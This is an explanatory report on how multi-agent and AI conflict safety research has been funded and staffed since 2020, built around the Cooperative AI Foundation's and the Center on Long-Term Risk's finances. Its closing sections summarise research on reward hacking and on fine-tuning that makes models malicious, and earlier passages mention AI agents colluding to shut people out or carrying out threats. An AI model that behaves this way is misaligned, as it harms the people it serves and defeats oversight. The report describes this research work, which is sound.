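# Funding and staffing of multi-agent and AI conflict safety research since 2020

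## What this research covers and why it was called neglected in 2020

Multi-agent safety is research on harms that arise from interactions among several AI systems. These harms can occur even when every system works as intended. Suppose two companies claim the same asset, worth 100 to either of them, and each hands the dispute to an AI agent that can concede or fight. If both fight, the first company wins with probability 0.6, and the fight costs each side 15. The first company would then expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45, and the second 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. An agent that concedes gets nothing, so each does better by fighting, whatever the other does. Both therefore fight, and the companies together end up with 70 instead of 100.

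Neither agent malfunctioned, and each did the best it could for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Yet the companies could have drawn lots at odds of 60 to 40 instead of fighting, and kept the 30 they lost. The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk. In his version, which he credits to the political scientist Robert Powell, two countries dispute a territory and a war simulator that both trust draws the lots.

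The example is a case of AI conflict, in which AI systems, or the parties they act for, harm each other even though a bargain better for all was available. Clifton takes two explanations from the study of war for why capable agents might miss that bargain. The parties may be unable to commit credibly to a settlement, since whoever loses the draw can still start the fight. Or each may hold private information about its own strength and have reason to misstate it. AI could change both conditions, because agents may be able to inspect one another or rewrite themselves, which would make both promises and threats easier to believe. Later work on AI conflict often looks for a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the original bargaining would have gone. Drawing lots is an SPI in expectation if the agents do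 it only when they would otherwise have fought.

Some harms between AI systems involve no bargaining. Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give the example of the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they trace to competing firms' use of trading algorithms. Multi-agent safety covers such accidents as well as conflict and collusion, in which agents cooperate at someone else's expense. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call for proposals, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, also includes security weaknesses specific to groups of agents and agency that emerges from a group of systems.

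Cooperative AI is research on making AI systems better at cooperating with each other and with people, and at helping people cooperate. It only partly overlaps with multi-agent safety. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the paper that set out the field, includes a translation tool that helps two people reach agreement, which has little to do with safety. The paper also warns that some cooperative skills are close to coercive ones, since an agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat.

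Single-agent alignment, research on making one AI system do what its developers or users intend, would not change the two companies' situation. Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, with one clear principal on top, and cooperation as a "horizontal" one among several principals whose wishes all count. Critch and Krueger classify the same problems by the number of humans and then the number of AI systems involved. In single/single delegation, one person, or one institution organised enough to act like one person, hands a task to one AI system, while in multi/multi delegation many people or institutions hand tasks to many systems.

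### The claims of 2020

The 2020 texts contain rather different complaints, though people often cite them together as showing that the multi-agent side of AI safety was neglected.

Clifton's agenda came first, in January, and covered catastrophic failures of cooperation among actors equipped with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He granted that economists, political theorists and others had long studied cooperation, and that machine-learning researchers were increasingly interested in it. But he thought ideas were still missing, because agents able to modify themselves, model each other closely and make credible commitments would call for "new conceptual tools", built on the older literature. He singled out surrogate goals, a proposal for deflecting threats, as little discussed. The agenda also invites people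 to work on its questions, which at least implies a shortage of researchers.

At the end of May, Critch and Krueger wrote that technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had focused primarily on single/single delegation, citing their review of five research agendas published between 2014 and 2018. On their reading, four of the five did not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders. The fifth had a section on law and ethics that one could read as addressing them. Five agendas are a small sample, though they include the best-known statements of the alignment problem from those years.

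The gap mattered to Critch and Krueger because of what they called the multiplicity thesis. Once somebody learns how to delegate safely to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control, the builders will have reason to sell copies, and rivals will replicate the system. Single/single delegation therefore turns into multi/multi delegation soon after it succeeds. Critch and Krueger acknowledged the optimistic reply that people have coordinated on technology before, as when governments signed the Montreal Protocol 14 years after scientists discovered the damage to the ozone layer. They did not predict whether coordination would succeed this time, and argued only that technical thinking should begin before it was needed. They also did not rank their 29 research directions. Twelve of these are single/single and four are multi/multi, so the report makes a weaker case for moving resources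 than its later reputation might suggest.

Dafoe and colleagues, in December, were the most explicit about what was lacking. They described prior work as "vast" but complained about how the research was organised, saying that productive conversations were not happening because researchers lacked a common direction, a shared theory and vocabulary, and deliberate contact between research communities. They presented cooperative AI as a bet on which conversations would be useful.

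They did identify one imbalance, which was that machine-learning research seemed to lean towards games of pure conflict. Researchers in the field had won fame with chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss and opponents have no reason to cooperate. To test for this lean, they used keywords to sort papers by type of game and counted citations. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. The imbalance looks real, though keywords are a rough proxy, and even in machine learning the great majority of these citations were to other kinds of work.

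### Critch's scores

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, posted on 19 November 2020, Critch gave ten existing research areas scores out of ten for their helpfulness in preventing an extinction-scale catastrophe, their educational value, and their neglect in 2015, 2020 and, as a forecast, 2030. He wrote that about half his motivation was the worry that progress in alignment, which is usually single/single, would not be enough to prevent such a catastrophe. The table gives the areas that involve several people or several AI systems, together with agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents, which includes much game theory) and two single/single areas for comparison.

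| Research area | Humans/AI systems | Helpfulness | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness in machine learning | Multi/single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Accountability in machine learning | Multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
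| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which researchers train several agents together by trial and reward, is the area most plainly about AI systems interacting, yet Critch scored its neglect at only 4 in 2020, below interpretability, and expected the score to fall to 0 by 2030. He expected the field to keep growing because interacting agents were so useful as a source of training material. He scored its helpfulness at only 2 because he thought it would most likely be used to help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He thought the most helpful part might be work on getting separately trained agents to cooperate when their aims compete, but he saw a risk that machines would learn to collude and shut people out.

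Critch gave his high neglect scores to other areas. Computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions, got a middling 5. Accountability got 7, but it concerns holding companies and institutions responsible for what their systems do, which is a different problem from two agents failing to reach a bargain. Only two of the ten areas involve more than one AI system. Critch did not rate AI conflict separately, presumably because he rated only areas that already had groups of people working in them.

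Critch scored neglect by comparing an area's technical progress with how much he thought it needed. He said he did not mean "buzz", and the scores do not measure funding or headcount. He noted that human–robot interaction, which he scored 4 for 2020, would have scored 3 if he had gone by the field's absolute size. He called all the scores "entirely subjective", and a drop from 7 to 5 cannot be checked against budgets or staff lists.

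Researchers who disagreed with Critch in replies to his post mostly disputed how important multi-agent research was. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, argued that if single/single alignment were solved, firms and governments could use aligned systems, and the systems themselves could take part in markets and democracies. He asked which remaining risks technical research could reduce. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, said the importance depended on how hard each problem was and on whether progress on the social side had to wait for progress on single systems. Both objections could hold even if hardly anyone was working on multi-agent problems. Sammy Martin, who was researching learning agents in voting problems, addressed neglect directly. He listed three recent papers and some unnamed earlier work, and thought that was "more or less it" for research on reinforcement-learning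 agents in social dilemmas, situations where everyone gains if all cooperate but each is tempted not to. He was too pessimistic, because Critch's own reading list included a 2018 paper on the subject by Edward Hughes and others.

### Who was working on it

None of these claims of neglect included a count of staff or money, so the 2020 baseline has to come from the authors' affiliations and passing remarks. The four texts had eleven authors in total. Clifton was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group focused mainly on s-risk, the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Critch was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The cooperative AI paper had eight authors. Its lead author, Allan Dafoe, was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The other seven were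 at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, one of them jointly with the University of Waterloo.

Eleven signatures are a poor measure of effort, because some of these people spent much of their time on other things and they had colleagues who signed nothing. Critch estimated that around half of the world's progress in agent foundations happened at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with what he called a relatively small staff. He named two university groups, Vincent Conitzer's at Duke and Joseph Halpern's at Cornell, as the other main clusters. The first workshop on cooperative AI took place that December at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, did not yet exist. GovAI, as Dafoe's centre is now known, says the December paper inspired the foundation's work.

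A handful of people at one or two small institutions were working specifically on AI conflict. Many more researchers, at DeepMind and in universities, studied multi-agent systems, but most of them would not have described their work as safety research.

### Neglect as a reason to give money

A problem is neglected when it receives few resources relative to its importance, and many philanthropists treat this as a reason to add more. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which began with a $15 million commitment from the donor Macroscopic Ventures, judges grants by neglectedness, importance and tractability. To assess neglectedness, it asks, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" If another laboratory would produce the same result a year later, the grant only brings the result forward by a year.

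The usual argument for funding neglected problems rests on diminishing returns. The first researchers in a field take the most promising problems and leave harder or duller ones to those who follow. In a simple model, the total benefit grows with the logarithm of spending, so the benefit of an extra dollar is I/x, where I is the importance of the problem and x is current world spending on it. An extra dollar therefore does 50 times as much good on a problem that receives $2 million a year as on an equally important one that receives $100 million.

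The advantage then depends on what counts toward x, and the amount of existing university research is an objection. Researchers had studied multi-agent systems since the 1970s and game theory for longer. If $48 million of that work each year served the same purpose as the $2 million, x would be $50 million and the advantage would shrink from 50 to 2. Those writing in 2020 knew about this earlier research and acknowledged it. Dafoe and colleagues included a short history of multi-agent research, covering auctions, negotiation, disaster response and robot teams. Their citation figures slightly support the objection, since economists and other multi-agent researchers, unlike those in machine learning, were already paying little attention to games of pure conflict.

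Their defence was that the older work did not substitute for the work they proposed. Clifton argued that AI agents would differ from the humans and states in existing models, especially in how they could make binding commitments. Dafoe and colleagues added that learning methods had only recently become strong enough to tackle the problem, and that conventions get locked in early, so work done before mass deployment is more valuable. These arguments are reasonable and show that some questions were open, but a donor also needs to know how much of the university work would have reached those questions without prompting. Low spending can also mean that a problem is hard to make progress on, which is why the foundation asks about tractability separately.

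### Counting money and people

The size of x also depends on which funding figure one uses. There are at least three: commitments (money a donor has promised), awards (money granted to a named recipient), and expenditures (money that accounts record as spent). The 2026 fund mentioned above was a $10 million commitment when its backers announced it. Its awards come later and support projects of one to two years, with up to $300,000 each in one tier and $300,000 to $1 million each in the other.

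Suppose a donor promises a charity $10 million. In its first two years, the charity awards $2.4 million to researchers and spends $1.5 million, of which $1.1 million is grant instalments and $0.4 million is for its own staff and events. Adding the three figures gives $13.9 million, although the donor promised only $10 million. That total counts the $1.1 million in instalments three times, as part of the promise, the awards and the spending.

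The second choice is what kind of work to count. A narrow count includes only work aimed at multi-agent safety or AI conflict. A broad count adds related work on multi-agent learning, game theory and agent infrastructure, the shared technical systems agents use to identify and deal with one another. If $0.6 million of the awards funds a study of why AI negotiators carry out threats and $1.8 million funds general work on multi-agent learning, the narrow count is $0.6 million and the broad count is $2.4 million.

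The same goes for people, who are best counted in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full working time for a year. A laboratory might have eight full-time researchers, two of whom spend half their time on AI conflict, while all the remaining time goes to multi-agent learning. It has one FTE on a narrow count and eight on a broad one. Comparing a narrow figure for 2020 with a broad one for 2026 would make the laboratory appear to have grown eightfold, even if nobody had joined it.

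## The Cooperative AI Foundation's commitment, income and spending

The $15 million commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation became public on 4 May 2021, in a commentary in *Nature*. An early version of the foundation's website described a "forthcoming charitable entity" with an "initial philanthropic commitment" and carried a statement from the donor, a Swiss nonprofit then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Neither the website nor the statement gave a timetable for payment. The donor became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and is now Macroscopic Ventures, so the same money appears in the records under three names.

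### A promise paid in instalments

People often call the $15 million an endowment. The entry *Cooperative AI Foundation* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, uses both "grant" and "endowment", and the foundation itself has written of its "philanthropic endowment". An endowment is usually a sum that a charity invests to fund itself from the returns. If the foundation had received $15 million in 2021 and drawn 4% a year, it would have had $600,000 a year to spend, more or less indefinitely.

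The donor pays the Cooperative AI Foundation in yearly instalments, and the foundation spends each instalment rather than preserving it as an endowment. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* records income of $3.0 million as "the 2024 tranche" of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. The charity's *Financial history*, published by the Charity Commission for England and Wales, lists endowment income of £0 for every year from 2022 to 2024.

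The foundation's trustees wrote that they hold its reserves in cash and do not use interest-bearing accounts. Investment income was £4 in the second half of 2022, £924 in 2023 and nothing in 2024. The foundation had £3.6 million in the bank at the start of 2024 and almost £4.0 million at the end. If the balance stayed near those levels all year, an account paying 4% would have earned about £150,000, or 15% of the foundation's grant spending that year.

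### From $15 million to $11.4 million

The four-year commitment of $11.4 million is $3.6 million smaller than the sum announced in 2021, but the donor does not seem to have cut it between one set of accounts and the next. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) gives the commitment as £8.95 million over four years, which equals $11.4 million at about $1.27 to the pound. At the same rate, the £2.36 million of donations in 2024 equals $3.0 million. The two reports almost certainly describe the same commitment in different currencies.

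Neither report gives the start year of the four-year period. If it runs from 2023 to 2026, the £2.42 million in donations that the foundation recorded in late 2022 came on top of the $11.4 million. At the time, a pound bought about $1.20, so the donations were worth $2.9 million and bring the total to $14.3 million. Start-up money from before July 2022 and rounding could account for much of the rest.

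If the four years run from 2022 to 2025, the $11.4 million already includes the late-2022 donation, and the whole $3.6 million is still unexplained. Most of it could be a gift to Carnegie Mellon University. According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, the donor committed $3 million to the university in September 2021 to help set up a laboratory on the foundations of cooperative AI, which would bring the total to $14.4 million. However, the entry lists the gift separately from the $15 million, and the Cooperative AI Foundation lists its own $500,000 grant to the same laboratory.

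Two incompatible explanations each come within $0.7 million of the announced sum, so a close fit is weak evidence for either. The 2023–2026 explanation is simpler because it counts only money that went to the foundation. But the donor may have scheduled only part of its promise, or changed its plans after 2021. The records are not enough to reconcile the figures firmly. The $11.4 million appears only in the trustees' narrative, which the auditors read for inconsistencies but do not cover in their opinion. In spring 2026 the foundation still described itself as backed by $15 million.

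The starting year affects how much of the commitment remained to be paid after 2024. About $6 million remained, in two more instalments of the same size, if the commitment covers 2023–2026, but only about $3 million if it covers 2022–2025.

### Income, spending and reserves

The totals in the table come from the Charity Commission, and the reserves and staff numbers from the filed accounts.

| Period | Income | Expenditure | Surplus or deficit | Reserves at end | Average employees |
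|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2022 | £2.42m | £0.09m | +£2.33m | £2.46m | 3 |
| 2023 | £1.97m | £2.35m | −£0.37m | £2.08m | 5 |
| 2024 | £2.37m | £1.73m | +£0.64m | £2.72m | 6 |

A company-data listing, *Cooperative AI Foundation*, shows that the foundation has also filed accounts for 2025 at Companies House, the British company register. The Charity Commission's published totals end with 2024. The foundation has published an impact report on its work to the end of 2024, but its *Blog* has no financial report for 2025.

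Over these 30 months the foundation recorded income of £6.76 million and spent 62% of it, £4.17 million (a little over $5 million). More than three and a half years after the *Nature* commentary, the accounts since July 2022 show spending of about a third of the announced $15 million.

At the end of 2024 the foundation had reserves of £2.72 million after debts. It held £3.96 million in cash and owed £1.29 million within a year. Its policy is to keep at least three months' operating costs in reserve, about £150,000, and its reserves were about 18 times that minimum. The trustees described them as "way in excess" of the policy. Without new income, the reserves would have covered about 19 months of spending at the 2024 rate.

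### Why spending lagged income

Most of the gap opened in 2022, partly for accounting reasons. The 2022 figures cover only six months, because the foundation moved the end of its financial year from June to December. Charities record a donation as income once they are entitled to the money and likely to get it, which may be before it arrives. On 31 December, the foundation was still waiting for about £2.26 million of the £2.42 million in income it recorded for late 2022. It had £201,436 in the bank, so it could not have spent much more than it did.

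The foundation was also slow to get started. It became a company on 30 June 2021 but registered as a charity on 12 December 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance* page. Its chief operating officer left in May 2023, and a new managing director did not arrive until November. In between, the staff rebuilt the grant process, and they opened the first call under the new rules only at the end of the year. Even so, it offered £1.81 million in grants in 2023 and spent more than it took in.

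The surplus of 2024 is more informative, because by then the foundation had both money and staff. The trustees had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research that year, depending on the quality of proposals. Grant spending, including PhD fellowships, came to £1.03 million. The foundation turned down nearly all applicants for research grants, so it lacked proposals it wanted to fund. The accounts cannot show whether good researchers were scarce, the call for proposals attracted the wrong people or the foundation's standards were too high. For 2025 the foundation wrote a more specific description of what it would fund and added a track for early-career researchers, which suggests that it at least partly blamed the call.

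An extra dollar given to the foundation in 2024 would probably have been saved at first rather than spent, which weakens the simple case for donating to this cause because it is neglected.

### Grants, events and staff

| Type of spending | July–December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | £12,750 | £1,811,577 | £1,028,238 |
| Events | £1,622 | £148,313 | £249,931 |
| Staff | £41,197 | £165,473 | £381,545 |
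| Other costs | £35,940 | £219,894 | £72,173 |
| Total | £91,509 | £2,345,257 | £1,731,887 |

Grants fell from 77% of spending in 2023 to 59% in 2024, while the share for staff rose from 7% to 22%. This was partly because grants were large in 2023 and smaller in 2024. The foundation was also doing more itself, including retreats, a summer school, an online curriculum and work on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Other costs fell mainly because of exchange rates and lower legal fees. The foundation lost £75,637 on currency in 2023 and gained £38,918 in 2024.

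The foundation records the full value of a grant as expenditure when it makes the offer, unless the offer has conditions still to be met. Its grant expenditure is therefore closer to what the previous section called awards. At the end of 2023 the foundation recorded £1.53 million in accruals and deferred income. The accounts do not break this figure down, but if nearly all of it was unpaid grants, recipients had received only about £0.3 million of the £1.81 million by then. Research counted as expenditure in the 2023 accounts may have hardly begun.

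The published totals for 2024 grants also differ. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, and the trustees gave £657,000, which covers new research grants. The £1.03 million in the accounts also includes £278,142 for PhD fellowships, plus smaller payments to partner programmes.

Audited accounts are good evidence of how much the foundation spent, when it recorded the spending and on what broad type of activity, but poor evidence of how much went to multi-agent safety. The notes mostly list universities and amounts without each project's subject, and the foundation's remit is the wider field of cooperative AI. The £2.85 million of grants in the table therefore belongs in a broad count, and a narrow count would require checking what each grant funded. Accounts also cannot show whether a university would have done the same work without the money, or whether the work was good. The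 trustees say that in 2023 they judged success mainly by whether the foundation had completed its planned activities. Tilli, the foundation's associate director for research and grants, wrote that many of the projects had not finished and that it was too early to draw conclusions about long-term impact.

The averages of three, five and six employees are an imprecise measure of staffing because they are headcounts, not full-time equivalents. Staff costs more than doubled in 2024 while the average headcount rose from five to six, so the cost per employee rose from about £33,000 to £64,000. Pay rises alone are unlikely to explain this increase. Some of the five employees in 2023 probably worked part-time or joined late in the year. The figures may also leave out contractors, since the foundation's small team is spread over several countries.

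The foundation had grown to 11 team members by 2026, according to its website. Five had research roles: a research director, an associate director and three research analysts. The other six worked on operations, grants, events, policy and communications. The five in research roles directly add at most five full-time equivalents to the field, and probably fewer, because the associate director also runs grants. Most of the foundation's effect on staffing therefore has to come through the people it funds elsewhere.

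### Trustees and the search for a chief executive

The five founding trustees were still on the board at the end of 2023. Allan Dafoe, who was lead author on the 2020 cooperative AI paper, chaired it. The others were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft; Gillian Hadfield, a professor of government and policy; and Ruairi Donnelly.

Most of the board changed in 2025. Amodei resigned on 1 March. Hadfield took over as chair on 15 May, while Dafoe stayed on as a trustee. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined the same day. On 6 June Donnelly resigned and Jesse Clifton, who wrote the 2020 agenda on AI conflict, joined. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, another author of the 2020 cooperative AI paper, joined on 2 October. OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, which uses data from the charity register, lists Hadfield,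 Dafoe, Tang, Clifton and Graepel as trustees. It no longer includes Horvitz, although the foundation's website still showed him in 2026.

Clifton's appointment puts an employee of the donor on the board, because he is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. Under the rules in the 2024 accounts, the trustees make the final decision on any grant above £50,000, down from £200,000 a year earlier. Having a donor's employee on the board is common in philanthropy, the foundation has a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest, and no trustee was paid in 2023 or 2024. But the connection makes the foundation's choices weaker evidence of independent interest in the field than a separate donor's would be.

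The Center on Long-term Risk's *Trustees' report* (2022) states that the center's staff had advised on the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation and given it administrative help. The foundation's donor also funded the center, which had previously advised the donor on grants. The donor was also an early investor in Anthropic, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Anthropic's chief executive was on the foundation's board for almost four years.

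The foundation depends almost entirely on this one donor. The Polaris instalment made up all of its donations in 2023, as did the $3.0 million instalment in 2024. Other income, mostly from events, was £21,393 and £8,165 in those years, plus a small amount of interest. Macroscopic can probably afford to continue, since it gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, ten times the foundation's 2024 instalment. But it also funds work on AI misuse and the welfare of AI systems, and a change in its priorities could remove nearly all of the foundation's income.

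The trustees appear to have seen the problem, since in early 2026 they advertised for the foundation's first chief executive, whose duties would include securing funds and building "a diversified funding base" (*Chief Executive Officer*, Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026). The salary was £90,000 to £140,000, and applications were due by 27 April. According to the notice, advanced agents were entering society much sooner than the founders had expected, and the foundation might have to rethink its activities and even what it means by cooperative AI. The $10 million fund announced in June adds Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA to the field's backers, though their money need not pass through the foundation's accounts.

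The foundation named Brigit Goebelbecker as its first chief executive on 8 September 2026, and she started in October (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). The managing director and research director had previously led the foundation jointly. Goebelbecker had worked on strategy at the UK government's AI Security Institute for two years, while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. If the four-year commitment began in 2023, she started about three months before it was due to end.

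## The Center on Long-Term Risk's budgets, staff and change of focus

Macroscopic Ventures also funds the Center on Long-Term Risk, the London charity that published Clifton's 2020 agenda. The center employs its own researchers, while the Cooperative AI Foundation mostly pays researchers at other institutions, so the center's accounts and staff lists give a better indication of how many people worked on AI conflict.

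### Why concern about s-risk led to AI conflict

The Center on Long-Term Risk began as a student group in Switzerland and coined the term "s-risk" in 2016, according to the history in its appeal to donors for 2023. Its staff prioritize reducing extreme suffering, and they expect that suffering on an astronomical scale would most likely involve transformative AI.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) named malevolence, accidents and conflict as possible sources of s-risk and explained why the center had chosen to focus on conflict. Staff thought conflict was among the most important, tractable and neglected sources, mainly because of threats. An extorter has reason to threaten whatever its target most wants to prevent. If the target cares about suffering, the obvious threat is to cause suffering, and the extorter may carry it out if refused, to keep later threats credible.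 Staff cited the Cold War as a precedent and expected advanced AI to raise the stakes.

The argument assumes that powerful AI systems will face rivals with different aims, and that some of them will carry out their threats. The center told donors that people who accept this but do not share its ethics could still value the work, because conflict between AI systems would be bad on most views. The center was less sure what to do about such conflict. *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* described the center's best candidate interventions as either indirect, such as doing more research, or not yet robust enough to implement.

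The Center on Long-Term Risk always worked on other topics alongside AI conflict. Some staff forecast AI progress or studied "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that an agent may have reason to cooperate with distant agents that reason the way it does, even though they cannot affect each other.

### Budgets and audited spending

The Center on Long-Term Risk was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, until the end of 2021 and kept its budgets in Swiss francs, according to its *Transparency* page. Its annual plans gave totals in dollars. It budgeted $994,000 for 2020 and, in the plans it posted on the EA Forum, $1.83 million for 2021. For 2022 it planned to spend 236,000 francs a month, or about £2.3 million over the year at its own exchange rate. The British charity's budget for that year was lower, partly because it left out costs that the Swiss charity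 would pay for the center.

The published budgets for later years are in pounds but cover different costs. The 2022 and 2023 budgets include £150,000 for the CLR Fund, through which the center makes grants to outside researchers. The 2024 budget leaves out the fund but includes depreciation, an accounting charge that spreads the cost of equipment and building work over several years. The 2025 budget leaves out both. The table therefore also gives running costs, which exclude depreciation and the fund's grants in every year.

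| Year | Planned budget | Planned running costs | Audited expenditure | Audited running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £2.10m | £1.92m | £1.72m | £1.68m |
| 2023 | £1.98m | £1.67m | £2.01m | £1.69m |
| 2024 | £2.26m–£2.97m | £2.11m–£2.81m | £2.36m | £1.94m |
| 2025 | £1.50m | £1.50m | – | – |

The plans come from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for 2022, the equivalent documents for 2023 and 2024, and its *2025 Budget*. For 2024 the center published a median estimate and a higher budgeted figure. The audited "2022" figure covers the 18 months from July 2021, when the charity registered. Nearly all of that spending probably fell in 2022, because the center moved its operations to the charity only at the end of 2021.

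In April 2026, the latest accounts on the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* page were for 2024. The center has filed each set of accounts on 30 or 31 October of the following year, so the lack of 2025 accounts did not suggest a problem.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's audited expenditure rose by 37% between 2022 and 2024. The breakdown in its *Annual report and financial statements* for 2023 and its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) shows that the increase came from spending on its office rather than a larger research group.

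| Type of spending | July 2021–December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | £881,977 | £937,419 | £856,649 |
| Premises and depreciation | £282,876 | £731,542 | £998,983 |
| Grants and scholarships | £4,878 | £34,004 | £137,486 |
| Other costs | £551,216 | £304,771 | £362,641 |
| Total | £1,720,947 | £2,007,736 | £2,355,759 |

Premises cost more than staff in 2024. The center had spent more than £560,000 improving a London office in 2022. It then gave notice to leave at the end of 2024, so it had to write off the improvements over two years. It also set aside £115,000 for repairs it might owe when it left. The write-off took no new cash, but it makes the later totals a poor measure of research. Without premises and depreciation, spending was slightly lower in 2024 than in the period to the end of 2022.

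Office costs also explain why the 2025 budget was smaller. The center planned to spend about £148,000 on rent and upkeep that year, a quarter of the 2024 figure. This saving accounts for the whole drop between the audited running costs for 2024 and those planned for 2025. The center expected to take in nearly £480,000 more than it spent.

### The 2023 shortfall

In late 2022 the center told donors that "recent events", which it did not name, had left it short of money. It cut its original 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. These and other savings left it with enough money for six months. It sought at least $750,000, enough for nine months, and ideally $3.18 million, enough for 15 months and a slightly larger team.

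Most of the cut was to gross salaries, which the center planned to reduce by a third, from £1,068,070 in 2022 to £718,366 in 2023. Planned employer pension contributions fell from £79,572 to £5,874. But planned rent more than doubled, from £171,544 to £365,000, because the center had already taken the larger office. Planned running costs therefore fell by only 13%.

The shortage was brief. The center received £3.04 million in 2023 and ended the year with a surplus of just over £1 million. Staff costs, including employer taxes and pensions, were £937,419, 16% more than planned. Nine employees earned £60,000 or more, up from three in the previous accounts. The pay cuts probably did not last the whole year.

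Hiring seems to have been a more lasting difficulty. Staff costs were about two-thirds of the planned amount in 2022 and about two-thirds of the median estimate in 2024. The center ended 2024 with £2.52 million in unrestricted reserves, more than a year's running costs, so a lack of money did not cause that year's underspending on staff.

### Staff and leadership

The center expected to employ 7.4 full-time equivalents in 2020 and had about 10 by the end of that year. At the start of 2022 it had about 14. The official averages are 15 employees for 2022, 13 for 2023 and 17 for 2024. The 2022 figure is a headcount and the later ones adjust for part-time work, so the apparent dip in 2023 may not be real.

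The 2023 accounts restate the 2022 average as 9 on the adjusted basis, which looks too low for a wage bill of £882,000. If the center averaged over 18 months, with almost nobody on the payroll for the first six, an average of 9 would mean about 13.5 during 2022 itself, close to the 14 it reported at the time. The 17 for 2024 is also hard to reconcile with the wage bill, because average staff numbers rose by a third from 2023 while staff costs fell by 9%. The center may have relied more on junior or temporary staff, and the trustees mention temporary contracts that ended late in 2024.

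Clifton, who had become executive director in August 2023, stepped down in January 2025. Tristan Cook took over as managing director, with Mia Taylor as research director. Taylor left in August, and Niels Warncke took over the empirical research. The center cut back its work on building a research community during these changes, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Clifton and Taylor had both joined the board of trustees by November 2026, so the center, like the Cooperative AI Foundation, has a trustee who works for Macroscopic Ventures.

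In November 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page listed nine staff, about as many people as in late 2020. Six were researchers, and the other three handled management, operations and the research community. The center also had four research affiliates, who work autonomously and are not listed as staff.

### From AI conflict to model personas

In accounts that a trustee signed in October 2025, the center said that most of its 2024 research was about preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. It also listed two projects planned for 2025, neither of them specifically about conflict. One was to study either the "personas" of language models or ways to automate conceptual research, and the other was to work out when attempts to reduce s-risk might backfire.

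By the end of 2025, the center's empirical researchers were studying how training produces undesirable personas. A persona is a character, such as a helpful or malicious one, that a model takes on and displays across many tasks. The conceptual researchers continued to work on safe Pareto improvements and drafted policies that AI companies could adopt to make their systems more likely to use these improvements.

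The best-known result from the empirical side is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a small set of examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour often becomes malicious in unrelated situations. Center staff collaborated on the paper that first described the effect. They later found that it can follow from examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In a further case study, the effect appeared even though the training examples contained no misaligned behaviour, so a developer cannot rule it out by filtering out bad examples.

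The center also led work on a partial remedy, inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, then remove it when the model is in use. The model tends to learn to behave that way when asked, and its general character changes less. Anthropic found that the technique prevented reward hacking and the broader misalignment that resulted. The center has since examined the method's weaknesses, and its publications in the first half of 2026 included *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, published in the same period, proposes an improvement.

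These are substantial results for a group this small, and the center was pleased that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had followed up on them. That interest also makes the research less neglected than AI conflict was in 2020. A donor who supported the center because hardly anyone else did its work would have less reason to fund the personas research, unless the center studies questions that the companies would not.

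The center gave two reasons for studying personas. It considers malicious personas an especially worrying kind of alignment failure in terms of s-risk, because a malicious system could cause far more suffering than an indifferent one. It also thinks personas are a useful way to reason about how a model will extend its training to new situations.

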